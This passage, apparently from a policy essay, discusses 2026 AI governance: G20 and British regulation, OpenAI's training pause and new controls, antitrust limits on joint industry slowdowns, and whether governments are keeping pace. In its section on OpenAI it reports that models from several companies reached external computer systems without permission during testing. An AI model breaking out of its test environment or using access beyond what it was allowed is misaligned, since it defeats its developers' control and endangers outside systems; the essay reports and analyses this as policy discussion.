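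The G20 is a sensible place to seek international agreement on AI because it includes both the United States and China. But it cannot enforce its decisions, and the Basel banking standards worked only where countries wrote them into their own laws. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee asked for such a bill in September. Waiting for other countries to act gives them another reason to delay. Unlike Pope Leo, who has to appeal to governments because he cannot pass laws for companies, Burnham leads a government that could propose such a law.

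### When a company stops itself

In 2026, models from several companies reached external computer systems without permission while their developers were testing them. The quickest response came from a company, OpenAI, which in August announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains these models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

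No government could have acted as fast as OpenAI, which had the information, the expertise and direct control of the machines, and did not need to persuade a court. It met two of the four conditions for a reliable authority better than any state, because it was better able to notice the danger and to stop it in time.

OpenAI's willingness to respond is less certain. It decided for itself when to pause, what to fix and when to restart, which it did after eleven days. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before its models first broke into outside systems. He also notes that its chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions", while it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. These two facts could mean that Altman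 is sincere but under financial pressure. A regulator would not face the same pressure, because it would not need to raise money from investors who expect the product to be released.

A company that pauses alone is also like the one that held back in the earlier example of ten, because it loses ground while its rivals continue. Pausing together could avoid this, but may be illegal in the United States. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an unlawful agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

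Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, because customers then get less or pay more. A safety motive is not necessarily a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members refused to compete on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court answered that Congress should decide whether competition was bad for the public. The subscribers still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, because executives who say similar things in public may just have read the same evidence.

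The court has also held since 1961 that competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. So American AI companies can safely campaign for a slowdown that the government would impose on all of them, but take a legal risk if they arrange one themselves. The law in effect encourages them to appeal to a higher authority. This may help explain why their executives have asked for limits so publicly, though it is also convenient for them to request a rule that may never be adopted.

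Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance without an exemption seems a reasonable compromise for sharing test methods and accident reports, but a long joint pause would probably need Congress to act. In the accord, the companies agreed to meet regularly about safety standards. The chairman of the FTC, which enforces antitrust law, helps run the task force. His role may reassure the companies, but customers could still sue.

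### Are institutions waking up in time?

An optimist could point to how much changed in 2026. The EU's powers over the most capable models came into force, Britain committed another £120 million to its institute, and the American and Chinese leaders went from trading accusations to discussing guardrails. The accord's signatories agreed on dates 65 days after signing it, whereas Britain took 33 years to go from Deane's warning about asbestos to its first dust rules. No deaths were needed to prompt these steps. Yudkowsky and Soares expected the world to dismiss each new near miss, but this time governments responded.

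Companies in Europe and California must now do quite a lot that they could lawfully have refused to do in January. Elsewhere in the West, companies have to do very little that is new, because most of the new measures give governments more information or record what companies say they intend to do. Companies can easily drop those promises, and governments can decline to enforce even binding rules, as the Trump administration did with the Biden administration's controls on model weights. The models have improved in the meantime, so governments may know more than they did a year ago but be further behind the technology.

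I agree more with the pessimist about whether governments have the power to act on dangerous AI, and more with the optimist about how much attention it gets. Attention alone is not enough, and more money for testing will not help an authority that cannot act on the results.

The weak point differs from one government to another, though, and some are easier to fix than others. Britain would need a new law, which a government with a majority in Parliament can pass in months. Most of the leading developers are outside Europe, and Europe can't do much about that. The United States has the companies, most of the advanced chip designs and a Congress that can legislate for both, so it mainly lacks the will to act. Political will can change overnight after a shock, but an inspectorate takes longer to build. The audits due to begin this winter could supply some of the people and methods it would need.

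By the end of January, anyone will be able to see whether the six companies have hired their auditors and written their standards. This will be a fairly weak test, because a company can do both without changing its products. A stronger test will come when an auditor, a government institute or the European Commission objects to a valuable model that its developer wants to release.
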